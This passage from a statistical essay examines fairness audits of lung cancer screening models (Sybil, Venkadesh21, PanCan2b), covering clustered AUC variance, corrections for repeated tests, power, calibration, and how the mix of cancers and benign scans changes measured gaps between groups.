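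Gaur and colleagues ran their AUC test on counts of scans, so it doesn't allow for clustering. They report 1,000 bootstrap resamples but don't say whether they drew people or scans. Their intervals for women and men are no wider than the formula gives for independent scans, which would be a little surprising if they had drawn people.

Researchers have several ways to do this properly. Nancy Obuchowski published a clustered version of DeLong's test in 1997, and the Cleveland Clinic's guide, *ROC analysis of clustered data with R*, works through her example of 65 arteries in 36 patients. The method first finds, for each diseased artery, the share of healthy arteries that it outscores, and does the reverse for each healthy artery. It then adds up the deviations from the AUC within each patient, and calculates the variance from the spread of these patient totals instead of from the single arteries:

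Var(*A*) = *S*₁₀ / *M* + *S*₀₁ / *N* + 2*S*₁₁ / (*MN*)

Here *M* and *N* are the numbers of diseased and healthy arteries (29 and 36). *S*₁₀ and *S*₀₁ measure the spread of the patient totals for each kind, and *S*₁₁ measures how the two totals vary together in patients who have both kinds, as 14 of the 36 patients did. For the first of the two radiologists who read the images, the sum is 0.0013/29 + 0.0022/36 + 2 × 0.0052/(29 × 36), or about 0.00012, giving a standard error of 0.011 for an AUC of 0.984.

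The last term would drop out of Gaur and colleagues' test, because they gave all of a person's scans the same label.

*Within-Cluster Resampling Methods for Clustered Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Data* describes a simpler method. The researcher picks one observation at random from each patient, calculates an ordinary AUC, repeats this many times and averages the results. The method requires no assumption about how strongly a patient's observations are correlated.

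The bootstrap also works if it resamples whole patients. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) resampled patients, with all of their images, 1,000 times to test for gaps between groups in models that mostly read chest X-rays. One of their test sets had 25,596 X-rays from 2,797 patients, about nine each, so treating the images as independent would have been a much bigger mistake than it is in lung screening.

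### Twenty-one tests, and 126 more

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty when no real gap exists. Gaur and colleagues tested 21 AUC gaps, so even if none were real, about one would be expected to reach p < 0.05. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 66%. They are not independent, since most of the tall participants are men, but running 21 tests still makes a false alarm more likely than running one.

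The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 21 tests, a gap must have a p-value below 0.0024 to count as significant. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm under 5%, however the tests are related, but it misses some real gaps.

Holm's method gives the same guarantee and misses fewer real gaps. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/21, the next with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Controlling the false discovery rate is a looser standard that allows some false alarms but aims to keep their expected share of the reported gaps under 5%. The usual procedure, by Benjamini and Hochberg, compares the *k*th smallest p-value with *k* × 0.05/21, finds the largest *k* that passes, and reports that gap and every gap with a smaller p-value.

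The table applies these limits to the three smallest p-values, calculated from the published AUCs and scan counts. The third column uses the standard error multiplied by 1.30.

| Gap | p, scans independent | p, standard error × 1.30 | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | False discovery limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sybil, sex | 0.0006 | 0.009 | 0.0024 | 0.0024 | 0.0024 |
| Sybil, height | 0.0010 | 0.011 | 0.0024 | 0.0025 | 0.0048 |
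| PanCan2b, BMI | 0.0013 | 0.013 | 0.0024 | 0.0026 | 0.0071 |

All three gaps remain significant after every correction for repeated tests if the scans are independent, but none does after any correction if the standard error is 30% larger. Neither clustering nor repeated testing is enough to overturn these results on its own, but together they make the results much less secure than "p < 0.001" suggests. The p-value for the sex gap stays below the Bonferroni limit only if clustering raises the variance by less than about a quarter. At 1.69 scans per person, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.38 between scans from the same person.

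It is debatable whether a gap by sex should have to meet a significance limit corrected for 21 tests. A researcher who had planned to test only Sybil, and only by sex, could reasonably use 0.05, and other researchers had tested Sybil for a sex gap before Gaur and colleagues did. But the earlier work involved repeated tests too. At two Boston hospitals, Sybil had a significant sex gap in only one of its six yearly scores, the sixth, with a p-value of about 0.01, compared with a Bonferroni limit of 0.0083 for six tests.

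Gaur and colleagues made many more comparisons, 126 in all, testing sensitivity and specificity across seven characteristics, three models and three thresholds. Fourteen of these are effectively duplicates, because Sybil's threshold for 90% specificity (0.058) is so close to the fixed 6% threshold that its results at the two are the same to two decimals. Even if there were no real gaps, 126 independent tests would produce about six false alarms.

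The most striking of these results is Venkadesh21's lower sensitivity for Black participants. At the cut-off for 90% specificity, the model flagged about 11 of their 28 malignant scans, against 366 of 530 from White participants. The standard test for two proportions, which divides the difference by its standard error assuming both groups have the same true rate, gives *z* = 3.3 and p of about 0.001. *KAISEN* (2026), a paper on auditing clinical risk models, notes that the effective sample size for such a comparison is the number of positive cases in the smaller group, which here is 28, not the group's 188 scans.

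A p-value of 0.001 is above the Bonferroni limit of 0.0004 for 126 tests. It still passes the false discovery rate test, because more than a dozen specificity gaps have far smaller p-values, and each of these raises the limit for the p-values ranked after it. Multiplying the standard error by 1.30 would raise the p-value to about 0.01. This is the best evidence for a racial gap in Venkadesh21. It is suggestive, but it could disappear if a few scans had been scored differently.

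### When two intervals overlap

For sensitivity and specificity, Gaur and colleagues called a gap between two groups substantial if the groups' 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. They did not calculate p-values for these measures. Many readers apply the same rule by eye to charts with error bars.

Requiring two 95% confidence intervals not to overlap is stricter than requiring p < 0.05. If two groups have the same standard error *s*, their intervals separate only when the gap exceeds 1.96*s* + 1.96*s*, or 3.92*s*. The standard error of the gap is only 1.41*s*, because independent errors partly cancel. The intervals therefore separate only when *z* exceeds 2.77, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.006.

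How much stricter the non-overlap rule is than the ordinary test depends on the relative sizes of the groups. If one group is far larger than the other, its interval is so narrow that it has little effect, and the rule approaches the ordinary test. For Venkadesh21's sensitivity by race, the standard errors are about 0.02 and 0.09, and the intervals stop overlapping at a p-value of about 0.02. The rule therefore requires stronger evidence when comparing women with men than when comparing White with Black participants.

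For example, at the cut-off for 90% specificity, Sybil flagged 63% of malignant scans from shorter people (interval 58% to 68%) and 52% from taller people (47% to 58%). The intervals touch, so Gaur and colleagues did not count this as a substantial gap, although an ordinary test gives a p-value of about 0.007.

Four of their 63 sensitivity comparisons passed the rule, and two of those are the same result by sex at Sybil's two nearly identical thresholds. A strict rule gives some protection against false alarms from repeated tests, but correcting the p-values is a better way to get it because the size of the correction is then known.

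### Not significant, and not shown to be equal

Venkadesh21's gap by sex (p = 0.92) and Sybil's gap by race (p = 0.77) are both far from significant, but only the Venkadesh21 result is evidence that a model ranks both groups about equally well.

In an equivalence test, the starting assumption is that the groups differ by enough to matter. The researcher uses clinical judgement to choose a margin, the largest gap that would be too small to matter. If a 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within that margin, the data rule out a larger gap. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, one for each end, each at 5%. The calculations below use a margin of 0.05.

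For Venkadesh21, the standard error of the gap between women and men is 0.018, and the 90% interval runs from −0.03 to 0.03, which is within the margin. Multiplying the standard error by 1.30 widens the interval only to −0.04 to 0.04. This is positive evidence that the model ranks women's and men's scans about equally well.

Sybil's gap by race is 0.01 with a standard error of 0.050, so the interval runs from −0.07 to 0.09 and extends beyond the margin at both ends.

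### How many cancers a test needs

The power of a test is the chance that it detects a gap of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, that requires a true gap of 2.80 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 for the significance threshold and 0.84 to allow for random error in the estimate.

According to Hanley and McNeil's sample-size table, a study comparing two separate groups needs 350 diseased and 350 healthy people in each group to tell an AUC of 0.85 from one of 0.90 with 80% power, using a one-sided test at 5%. Screening data contain many more benign scans than malignant ones, which reduces the number of cancers required, but not by much.

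The White participants in Gaur and colleagues' test had 530 malignant scans and an AUC of 0.89. Suppose a smaller group has a true AUC of 0.84 and nine benign scans for every malignant one. To detect this gap of 0.05 with 80% power, the standard error must be at most 0.018. Solving the formula for *n*₁ gives about 275 malignant scans in the smaller group.

The test set has 28 from Black participants, and Venkadesh21's full training set has only 56. If the scans came in clusters like those in the NLST, the number required could rise to as many as 465, which no reanalysis of the trial will reach.

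With 28 malignant scans, the test had about a 17% chance of detecting a true AUC gap of 0.05. The smallest gap it could detect with 80% power is about 0.16, such as an AUC of 0.73 against 0.89. A gap that large would make the model much less useful for the smaller group, and the test could easily miss smaller gaps.

Published sample-size tables can understate how many people a fairness study needs if they were calculated for a different kind of comparison. Emir, Can and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*, calculated that a study needs between 36 and 142 participants per group to detect an AUC difference of 0.10, and between 909 and 3,709 to detect one of 0.02. Their "groups" are cases and controls, and every participant takes both of the tests being compared. The smallest figures depend on a strong correlation between the two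 tests, which cancels much of the error. A comparison of Black with White participants has no such correlation, so it would need more people than these tables indicate.

### Why small groups seem to differ more

Sampling error also makes gaps look larger on average than they are. An estimate can err in either direction, but the size of a gap can't be negative, so two groups with identical true performance will almost always show some gap. If Venkadesh21 had a true AUC of 0.89 for both Black and White participants, samples of this size would show an average gap of about 0.03, in one direction or the other.

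The effect grows when researchers report the gap between the best and worst of several groups. Five groups the size of the NLST's Black group, all with a true AUC of 0.89, would show an average gap of about 0.10. Lotfinia and colleagues cite Lum and colleagues on this problem and compare each observed gap with the gaps that arise by chance when the groups perform equally.

The square of an observed gap is, on average, the square of the true gap plus the variance of the estimate, so a simple correction is to subtract the variance. For Venkadesh21 by race, 0.07² is 0.0049 and the variance is 0.0026, which leaves 0.0023 and suggests a true gap nearer 0.05. For Sybil by sex, the same subtraction changes 0.07 only to 0.067. Lum and colleagues developed a corrected estimate of this kind for the variation among any number of groups. With only two groups, the corrected figure is very uncertain. It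 also corrects only for sampling error, and not for the fact that these two gaps attracted attention because they were among the largest of many.

Shrinkage can also improve the estimate for each small group by using information from the others. It moves each group's AUC towards the overall figure, and does so more strongly when the group has few cancers. The weight on a group's own result is *τ*² / (*τ*² + *s*²), where *s* is its standard error and *τ* is the typical spread of the true AUCs across groups. If *τ* is 0.03, the Black participants' result for Venkadesh21 has a weight of 0.26, and its AUC moves from 0.82 to about 0.87. If *τ* is 0.05, the weight is about 0.5 and the AUC moves to about 0.855.

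*τ* is hard to estimate reliably from a handful of groups. Shrinkage gives better estimates on average across all groups, but if the model really does perform poorly for one small group, shrinkage will hide part of the problem. A careful report would give the raw figure as well.

Structured regression borrows information in another way. It fits one equation in which sex, height, race and the other characteristics each raise or lower the AUC by some amount, instead of calculating a separate AUC for every combination. Seven characteristics with two groups each make 128 combinations, but the equation needs only seven terms and a starting value. In Gaur and colleagues' data, for example, tall women supplied only 10 malignant scans, too few for a useful separate AUC. The equation would estimate their AUC using data from all the women and all the tall people.

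This works if the effects roughly add up. If a model did badly only for Black women, the equation would wrongly spread their shortfall over all women and all Black participants. Researchers can add terms for particular combinations and shrink them towards zero, so that a combination stands out only if it has enough cancers to support the finding. The NLST data have 28 malignant scans from Black participants, 15 of them from women, so they could show a shortfall specific to Black women only if it were very large.

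## Errors at a fixed threshold, and calibration

A risk score changes a patient's care only when it crosses a threshold. Under the International Lung Screening Trial's 6% threshold, a PanCan2b score of 6.1% brings the next scan forward to three months and a score of 5.9% does not, although the two risks are almost the same. Clinics accept this because they have only a few actions available, and a written cut-off makes radiologists make the same choice.

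At a 6% threshold, a false alarm leads to an extra scan, with its radiation and three months of worry. At a higher threshold the next step may be a biopsy, so each false alarm does more harm. A missed cancer leads to a delay, during which the tumour can grow or spread.

A threshold implies a judgement about how many false alarms do as much harm as one missed cancer. If that number is *M*, flagging a person with risk *p* is worthwhile when *p* × *M* is greater than 1 − *p*. At a threshold of 6%, the two sides are equal when *M* is 0.94/0.06, or about 16, so a clinic that uses 6% is in effect treating one missed cancer as equal to 16 false alarms. At Venkadesh21's cut-off for 90% specificity, 0.222, *M* is 3.5.

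Even a good model produces many false alarms when cancer is rare. *External validation and recalibration of the Brock model* (Winter, Aberle and Hsu, 2019) tested the Brock model on 7,879 nodules from the NLST's first round of scans. Within two years, 222 of these nodules proved malignant. At a threshold of 6.5%, the model flagged 80% of the malignant nodules and only 10% of the benign ones. But because there were far more benign nodules, 82% of the flagged nodules were false alarms.

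### The extra weight for women in PanCan2b

PanCan2b ranks women's scans (AUC 0.78) about as well as men's (0.79). But at the 6% threshold, Gaur and colleagues found a specificity of 0.69 for women and 0.77 for men. The model wrongly flagged about 690 of the 2,226 benign scans from women, and at the men's rate it would have flagged about 510.

Sensitivity was also higher for women, at 0.73 compared with 0.68 for men, a difference of about 12 of the women's 244 malignant scans. Given the 180 extra false alarms, that is 15 false alarms for each extra cancer detected, close to the ratio that a 6% threshold implies. This ratio is rough because the sensitivity gap is small, and the 12 could easily be none or 30.

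At the stricter cut-off of 0.165, which gave 90% specificity overall, the model flagged 47% of malignant scans from women and 33% of those from men. The two confidence intervals do not overlap.

Both gaps come largely from the 0.6011 that PanCan2b adds to the log-odds of every nodule in a woman. This multiplies the odds by *e*^0.6011, or about 1.82. Findings that score 4% in a man (odds of 0.0417) therefore score 7.1% in a woman (odds of 0.076). With those scores, the woman has her next scan in three months, while the man waits at least a year.

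By the same calculation, a woman reaches 6% with findings that would score 3.4% in a man, so the clinic in effect uses a different threshold for each sex.

Winter and colleagues print the full equation, so the difference between men and women can be expressed in millimetres. For a 62-year-old with one solid, smooth-edged nodule in an upper lobe, no emphysema and no family history of lung cancer, the score reaches 6% when the nodule is 10.0 mm across in a man and 8.1 mm in a woman. In this formula, being a woman counts as much as being 21 years older and twice as much as having emphysema.

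Removing the sex term would not change the AUC for either sex, but the model would flag fewer cancers and raise fewer false alarms among women.

### Whether the weight is right

A higher score for women is justified if they have cancer more often than men with the same findings. The Canadian data used to build the formula suggested that they do, but the NLST data support this only weakly.

In Winter and colleagues' dataset, women made up 38.7% of the participants with cancer and 38.8% of those without. These raw shares aren't enough to judge the formula's weight for women, which compares women with men whose nodules and other risk factors are alike. So Winter and colleagues re-estimated every weight in the formula from the NLST scans. The weight for women fell from the Canadian value of 0.6011 to 0.19, which multiplies the odds by about 1.2. The interval, from −0.17 to 0.55, includes no effect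 and just excludes the Canadian value. With a weight of 0.19, a man's 4% risk would become 4.8% in an otherwise similar woman, which is still below the threshold.

Other versions of the model give women a weight closer to the original. When Winter and colleagues added pack-years and changed how nodule size entered the equation, the weight for women rose to 0.34 (−0.04 to 0.71). This would make sense if women, who had smoked less, got cancer after fewer cigarettes than men did. The best-fitting version shrank all the original weights, including the one for sex, which fell to about 0.50. But PanCan2b has no term for smoking, so 0.19 is probably the fairer comparison.

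Studies of other patients disagree, partly because few compare similar groups. *Gender Disparities and Lung Cancer Screening Outcomes* followed 4,309 people who had never smoked and whose first screening scan showed a nodule. It grouped them by Lung-RADS category, which depends mostly on a nodule's size and type. Cancer was more common among women than men in every category, from 1.1% against 0.9% in the least suspicious to 38.5% against 25.8% in the most suspicious. With the four categories pooled, women had about 1.5 times men's odds of cancer, with an interval from about 1.0 to 2.2. However, PanCan2b came from a trial of smokers, and cancer may behave differently in people who have never smoked.

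*The determinants of lung cancer after detecting a solitary pulmonary nodule* seems to contradict this. Of 413 patients whose CT scan showed a single nodule, 21.5% of the men and 12.5% of the women had lung cancer. But these rates are not adjusted for smoking or nodule size, and among the study's chest X-ray patients with spiculated nodules, 60% of women and 45% of men had lung cancer. *Relationship between size and other radiological features with malignancy in pulmonary nodules* describes the link with sex as unclear. It cites data on 7,240 patients with chance findings, in which 3.9% of women and 3.4% of men had cancer, and reports no significant link in its own data. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Assessment of the cancer risk factors of solitary pulmonary nodules*, did adjust for smoking. In their model of 1,078 Chinese patients who had needle biopsies, female sex remained a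 predictor alongside pack-years.

A weight above zero therefore seems reasonable, perhaps between 0.2 and 0.4, but 0.6 looks too large for American screening participants. In Gaur and colleagues' test, about 21% of the women's scans that PanCan2b flagged were malignant, compared with 24% of the men's. That difference would fit with women's scores being somewhat too high, but it could also be due to chance.

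### Missed cancers among Black participants

At the cut-off that gives 90% specificity overall, Venkadesh21's sensitivity was 0.39 for Black participants and 0.69 for White participants. It flagged about 11 of the 28 malignant scans from Black participants, but would have flagged about 19 if its sensitivity had been the same as for White participants.

Gaur and colleagues give the 0.39 a 95% interval of 0.21 to 0.59, or about 6 to 17 scans. This does not overlap the interval for White participants, which is 0.65 to 0.73. But the gap is one of 126 comparisons, and it remains statistically significant only under the looser correction for repeated tests.

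The gap shrinks at 6%, the threshold that clinics use with PanCan2b. At that threshold, Venkadesh21 flagged 21 of the 28 malignant scans from Black participants, compared with the 25 expected if it had flagged them at the same rate as those from White participants, and the intervals for the two groups overlap. Sybil also had lower sensitivity for Black than White participants at its own cut-off for 90% specificity (0.43 against 0.59), while PanCan2b's sensitivity was nearly equal for the two groups (0.36 against 0.38).

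Venkadesh21 also raised fewer false alarms among Black participants. Its specificity was 0.93 for Black participants and 0.90 for White participants at the strict cut-off, and 0.76 and 0.69 at the 6% cut-off. A model that flags fewer cancers and fewer healthy people in one group is probably scoring that whole group too low. PanCan2b shows the opposite pattern in women. A lower cut-off for Black participants would catch some of the missed cancers but raise more false alarms. It would not fix any real weakness in the model's ranking, which the AUC of 0.82 may reflect.

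A low score is therefore less reassuring for Black patients. Among the scans that Venkadesh21 did not flag at the strict cut-off, about 10% of those from Black participants were malignant (17 of 166), compared with 3.5% of those from White participants. Most of the missed scans came from people with high blood pressure, but dividing the data this way leaves even fewer cancers to count.

### Who gets the false alarms

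There are many more benign scans than malignant ones, so gaps in specificity are easier to establish than gaps in sensitivity. The table shows each model's specificity at the cut-off where it catches 90% of all cancers.

| Groups compared | Venkadesh21 | Sybil | PanCan2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women / men | 0.68 / 0.65 | 0.56 / 0.46 | 0.37 / 0.50 |
| Black / White | 0.73 / 0.66 | 0.59 / 0.50 | 0.37 / 0.45 |
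| BMI under 25 / 25 or more | 0.62 / 0.68 | 0.46 / 0.53 | 0.39 / 0.47 |
| Over 61 / 61 or under | 0.64 / 0.70 | 0.45 / 0.57 | 0.39 / 0.51 |
| No high school diploma / diploma | 0.55 / 0.67 | 0.36 / 0.51 | 0.36 / 0.45 |

All three models raise more false alarms among people with a BMI under 25, and the two groups' intervals do not overlap for any model. Venkadesh21's false positive rate is 0.06 higher in the lower-BMI group, which amounts to about 100 extra false alarms among that group's 1,690 benign scans. Sensitivity hardly differs by BMI. At the 6% threshold, for example, Venkadesh21 flagged 88% of malignant scans in the lower-BMI group and 89% in the higher-BMI group.

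All three models also raise more false alarms among older people and among those without a high school diploma. For Venkadesh21 and Sybil, the education gap is the largest of all, although only 360 benign scans came from people without a diploma.

Sybil's gap by sex differs from PanCan2b's because Sybil separates malignant from benign scans less well in men. At the cut-off in the table, it raised false alarms on 54% of men's benign scans and 44% of women's. At its cut-off for 90% specificity, the false alarm rates were equal, but it flagged only 53% of malignant scans from men, compared with 66% from women. A separate threshold for men would therefore reduce one type of error only by increasing the other. Separate thresholds could remove most of PanCan2b's gap, because its AUC is nearly the same for both sexes.

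### Calibration

Using a 6% threshold means accepting 16 false alarms to avoid one missed cancer only if nodules scored at 6% have a 6% chance of being cancer. Calibration is this agreement between predicted risk and the observed cancer rate. If a model is well calibrated, about six of every 100 nodules it scores at about 6% are cancer.

Researchers usually check calibration by sorting scans into bands by score and comparing the average score in each band with the share that proved malignant. Winter and colleagues also condensed the comparison into two numbers by fitting a line to the NLST outcomes:

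true log-odds = *α* + *β* × (log-odds from the Brock model)

Perfect calibration gives *α* = 0 and *β* = 1. Here *β* was 0.97, so the spread of the scores was about right, but *α* was −0.59, so the scores were too high throughout. Re-estimating *α* with *β* fixed at 1 gave −0.54, which multiplies the odds by 0.58. A score of 6% from the original formula therefore meant a risk of about 3.6% in the NLST. At that risk, using the 6% threshold means accepting 27 false alarms to avoid one missed cancer, instead of 16. The correction left the AUC unchanged at 0.905.

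A model can be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated for each group if, for example, its scores are too high for women and too low for men by amounts that cancel out. Gaur and colleagues judged fairness by error rates, in line with their reading of JustEFAB, and did not compare calibration between groups. They also mention the Algorithmic Bias Playbook by Obermeyer and colleagues, which prioritizes calibration curves. The choice between error rates and calibration matters because a model generally cannot satisfy both standards.

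### Why equal calibration and equal error rates conflict

In Gaur and colleagues' test set, 15% of scans from Black participants and 10% of scans from White participants were malignant. When cancer rates differ like this, no imperfect model can be calibrated in both groups and also have the same error rates in both at every threshold.

The proof takes a few lines. Let *p* be a group's cancer rate, *a* the average score of its malignant scans and *b* the average score of its benign ones. The average score of the whole group is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*. If the model is calibrated, this average must equal the cancer rate:

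*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* = *p*

Moving the terms around gives

*b* / (1 − *a*) = *p* / (1 − *p*)

If sensitivity and specificity are the same in both groups at every threshold, then malignant scans have the same distribution of scores in both groups, and so do benign scans. This makes *a* and *b*, and therefore the left side of the equation, the same for both groups. But the right side is 28/160, or 0.175, for Black participants and 530/4,993, or 0.106, for White participants, so the two conditions can't both hold.

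Perfect prediction is the exception, because if every cancer scores 1 and every benign scan scores 0, the first equation becomes *p* = *p*, which is true for any cancer rate. An imperfect model may also have equal error rates at one threshold by coincidence, but not at every threshold.

The conflict is easier to see with a single cut-off. Suppose a model flagged 69% of malignant scans and 10% of benign ones among both Black and White participants. Of the flagged scans, 55% of those from Black participants and 42% of those from White participants would be malignant, so a flag would indicate a different risk in each group. To lower the 55% to 42% without missing more cancers, the model would have to flag about 16.5% of benign scans from Black participants instead of 10%.

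The BMI results look much like this trade-off. Among people with a BMI under 25, 11.0% of scans were malignant, compared with 9.3% among heavier people. At the 6% threshold, Venkadesh21 raised false alarms on 34% of benign scans from lighter people and 28% from heavier people, and about 24% of the flagged scans were malignant in both groups. Sybil shows the same pattern at 6%, with about 40% of flagged scans malignant in both groups. Forcing the false alarm rates to match would make a flagged scan less likely to be malignant in one group than in the other. The trade-off does not fully explain PanCan2b's gap, since its AUC is also clearly lower for lighter people.

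The difference in cancer rates cannot explain Venkadesh21's gap by race either. A calibrated model gives higher scores on average to the group with more cancer, which tends to raise both sensitivity and false alarms in that group. Black participants had the higher cancer rate, but Venkadesh21 had lower sensitivity and fewer false alarms among them. The difference in cancer rates is uncertain, however. It rests on the same 28 malignant scans, and its p-value is about 0.06 after allowing for repeated scans of the same people.

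The conflict does not arise for women and men, because 9.9% of women's scans and 9.8% of men's were malignant. PanCan2b's error rates therefore do not have to differ between the sexes.

### Calibration of the models that choose whom to screen

The largest study of calibration by race covers models such as PLCOm2012, which are used to select people for screening and do not analyse nodules or scans. Canadian provinces have used PLCOm2012 in their screening programmes since 2022, according to AJMC (2026).

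*Performance of Lung Cancer Risk Prediction Models* (Feng, Guida and colleagues, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, 2026) tested 16 models on 641,830 American adults from 12 cohorts. All were aged 50 to 80 and had smoked, and they included 39,872 Black, 9,781 Hispanic and 6,390 Asian participants. For each group, the researchers divided the number of cancers a model predicted by the number that occurred. Among Black participants this ratio was below 0.75 for 11 of the 16 models, so these models predicted fewer than three cancers for every four that occurred.

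The models also ranked people less well in some groups. For 15 of the 16 models, the AUC was lower among Black than White participants, and for 13 it was lowest among Asian participants. A likely reason, according to epocrates' *Lung cancer risk models beat USPSTF criteria* (2026), is that researchers built and tested nearly all of these models in mainly White populations.

Even so, the models did better than the simpler rule they might replace. The US Preventive Services Task Force recommends screening for people aged 50 to 80 with at least 20 pack-years who smoke now or quit within the past 15 years. Feng and colleagues set each model's threshold to select the same share of participants as this rule, 38.0%. Selecting people with any of the models meant screening fewer people per cancer on average, and the racial differences in that number were smaller than under the rule. PLCOm2012 did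 best, with an average of 36.5 people screened per cancer.

No model or rule could do best on eligibility, sensitivity and efficiency while also narrowing the racial differences in them. Cancer rates and smoking histories differ between groups, so a threshold that makes one measure equal across groups will generally leave another unequal.

The NLST has too few malignant scans from Black participants for a similar check of nodule models' calibration by race. With 28 such scans, a predicted-to-observed cancer ratio of 0.75 would have a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 1.1, even if every scan came from a different person.

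## How the mix of patients and cancers changes an AUC

An AUC depends on which cancers and which benign scans a test set contains, but not on how common cancer is, because it is calculated from pairs of one malignant and one benign scan. Two groups with different kinds of cancer can have different AUCs even if the model ranks each kind equally well in both groups.

### An average over types of cancer

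Because the AUC is an average over malignant scans, a researcher can sort the cancers into types and average type by type. The answer is the same as long as each type counts in proportion to its size. If the benign scans stay the same,

AUC = *w*₁*A*₁ + *w*₂*A*₂ + …

Each *w* is the share of the cancers that belong to one type, and each *A* is the AUC for that type alone.

The Korean test of Sybil shows how much the types can differ. In *External Testing of a Deep Learning Model for Lung Cancer Risk*, Lee, Chae and colleagues (2025) used LDCT scans taken at one health-check centre between January 2004 and December 2021. They included 18,057 people aged 50 to 80 with at least one follow-up scan; the median age was 56, and 62% were men. Within six years, doctors diagnosed lung cancer in 92 of them (0.5%). There were 24 cancers among the 2,848 heavy smokers (at least 20 pack-years) and 41 among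 the 9,943 never or light smokers. Lee and colleagues also separated cancers visible on the first scan from those that appeared later.

| Group | AUC, visible cancers | AUC, future cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy smokers | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Never- and light smokers | 0.89 | 0.56 |

Take two imaginary groups of never- and light smokers with the same benign scans. In the first, 80% of the cancers are already visible, so the AUC is 0.8 × 0.89 + 0.2 × 0.56 = 0.82. In the second, 50% are visible, and the AUC is 0.5 × 0.89 + 0.5 × 0.56 = 0.73. Sybil ranks visible cancers equally well in both groups, and future cancers equally well too. (The figures for visible cancers come from Sybil's one-year score and those for future cancers from its six-year score, so this is only an illustration, but the arithmetic would be the same for a single score.)

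The AUC gap between the groups is the difference in their shares of visible cancers multiplied by the difference between the two AUCs, or 0.3 × 0.33 = 0.10. With the heavy smokers' AUCs, the same difference in shares gives a gap of 0.07, as large as Sybil's gap between women and men in Gaur and colleagues' test.

The mix can't explain everything in the table, because Sybil did worse for light smokers on both types of cancer. Suppose 80% of heavy smokers' cancers and 50% of light smokers' cancers were visible. The AUCs would be 0.89 and 0.73, a gap of 0.17 before rounding. If 65% were visible in both groups, the AUCs would be 0.86 and 0.77, and the gap would shrink to 0.08. So the mix would account for about half of the original gap.

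Whether the other half of the gap is a weakness of the model depends on how finely we divide the cancers. Hall (2025), in *Can Deep Learning Enhance Low-Dose Chest CT Assessment of Lung Cancer Risk?*, quotes Lee and colleagues' explanation that cancers in people who have smoked little are more often subsolid, meaning they look hazy on CT instead of dense. Sybil was trained on heavy smokers, so its training data may have included too few subsolid cancers. If it also ranks subsolid cancers poorly in heavy smokers, the mix of cancers explains the remaining gap.

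The Korean figures are imprecise. The AUC of 0.56 comes from at most 41 cancers. Even if all 41 were included, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a confidence interval from 0.47 to 0.65, which includes 0.5, the value expected from guessing. Lee and colleagues also note that the centre had no standard follow-up schedule.

Li (2025), in *Performance of Lung Cancer Prediction Models for Screening-detected, Incidental, and Biopsied Pulmonary*, ran Sybil on NLST participants with nodules and reported an AUC of 0.899 for 119 non-small-cell cancers and 0.728 for 18 small-cell cancers, the fast-growing type. The average of the two, weighted by the number of cancers, is 0.877. This is close to the AUC of 0.879 for all 147 cancers, including ten outside these two counts. In a group where 30% of the cancers were small-cell, the same two figures would give an overall AUC of 0.85.

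The model and the setting affect which type of cancer is harder to rank. Among nodules that doctors at Vanderbilt University Medical Center had found by chance, the Brock model had an AUC of 0.79 for small-cell cancers and 0.69 for non-small-cell cancers. More small-cell cancers in a group would therefore raise the Brock model's AUC in that setting but lower Sybil's AUC in screening.

### Clear scans and scans with nodules

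The same averaging applies to the benign scans. A scan without any nodule is usually easy to tell from a malignant one, so including many clear scans tends to raise the AUC. Suppose a model has an AUC of 0.99 against clear scans and 0.84 against benign scans with nodules. Its overall AUC is 0.915 if half of the benign scans are clear and 0.84 if none are.

Sybil's results on the NLST vary this much. Four teams tested it on scans from the trial, and each chose the scans differently. One was the French company Median Technologies, which wanted to compare Sybil with its own nodule model. The company left out people whose cancers were purely hazy, over 30 mm across or in the centre of the chest, and those whose cancer its radiologists couldn't find on the scan (Bodard, Baudot and colleagues, 2025, *Rethinking Lung Cancer Screening*).

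| Tested by | Scans counted as malignant | Scans counted as benign | Sybil's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodard and colleagues | The last scan before a diagnosis, at most a year earlier, with the exclusions above | Earliest scan of each person without cancer | 0.94 |
| Sybil's developers | Diagnosis within one year | All other scans, many without nodules | 0.92 |
| Li | Diagnosis within two years | People with a confirmed outcome, nearly all with a nodule | 0.88 |
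| Gaur and colleagues (White participants) | Any lung cancer diagnosis | Scans with at least one nodule | 0.84 |

The AUC of 0.94 comes from a test set with at most 66 people with cancer, so its difference from 0.92 could easily be due to chance. The drop from 0.92 to 0.84 is larger, and those two test sets differ in their labels and in whether they include clear scans.

The labels alone could explain the drop. When Zakkar and colleagues reran Sybil on the developers' test participants, the AUC for White participants was 0.918 for the 139 cancers diagnosed within one year and 0.752 for the 567 diagnosed within six. These figures imply an AUC of about 0.70 for cancers diagnosed in years two to six, though this is approximate because the two AUCs come from different yearly scores. If about 65% of the malignant scans in Gaur and colleagues' test came from the year before diagnosis, the mix would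 produce an AUC of 0.84 without any change in the benign scans.

The missing clear scans could also have lowered the AUC. If the AUC were 0.99 for clear scans and 0.84 for other benign scans, a set in which 53% of the benign scans were clear would have an AUC of 0.92. Removing the clear scans would lower it to 0.84. The published figures don't show how much each difference contributed.

Li's set weakly suggests that the labels matter more. Of its 898 participants, 896 had a nodule of at least 4 mm, yet Sybil's two-year AUC was 0.88, slightly above the 0.86 that Massachusetts General Hospital reports for two years on the developers' test set. The two sets may differ in other ways, including how long before a diagnosis the scans were taken.

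The AUC fell by 0.08 within one racial group, one trial and one model. That drop is larger than any gap between groups that Gaur and colleagues found for Sybil, so a modest difference in how two groups' scans are selected for a test set could produce a gap as large as those.

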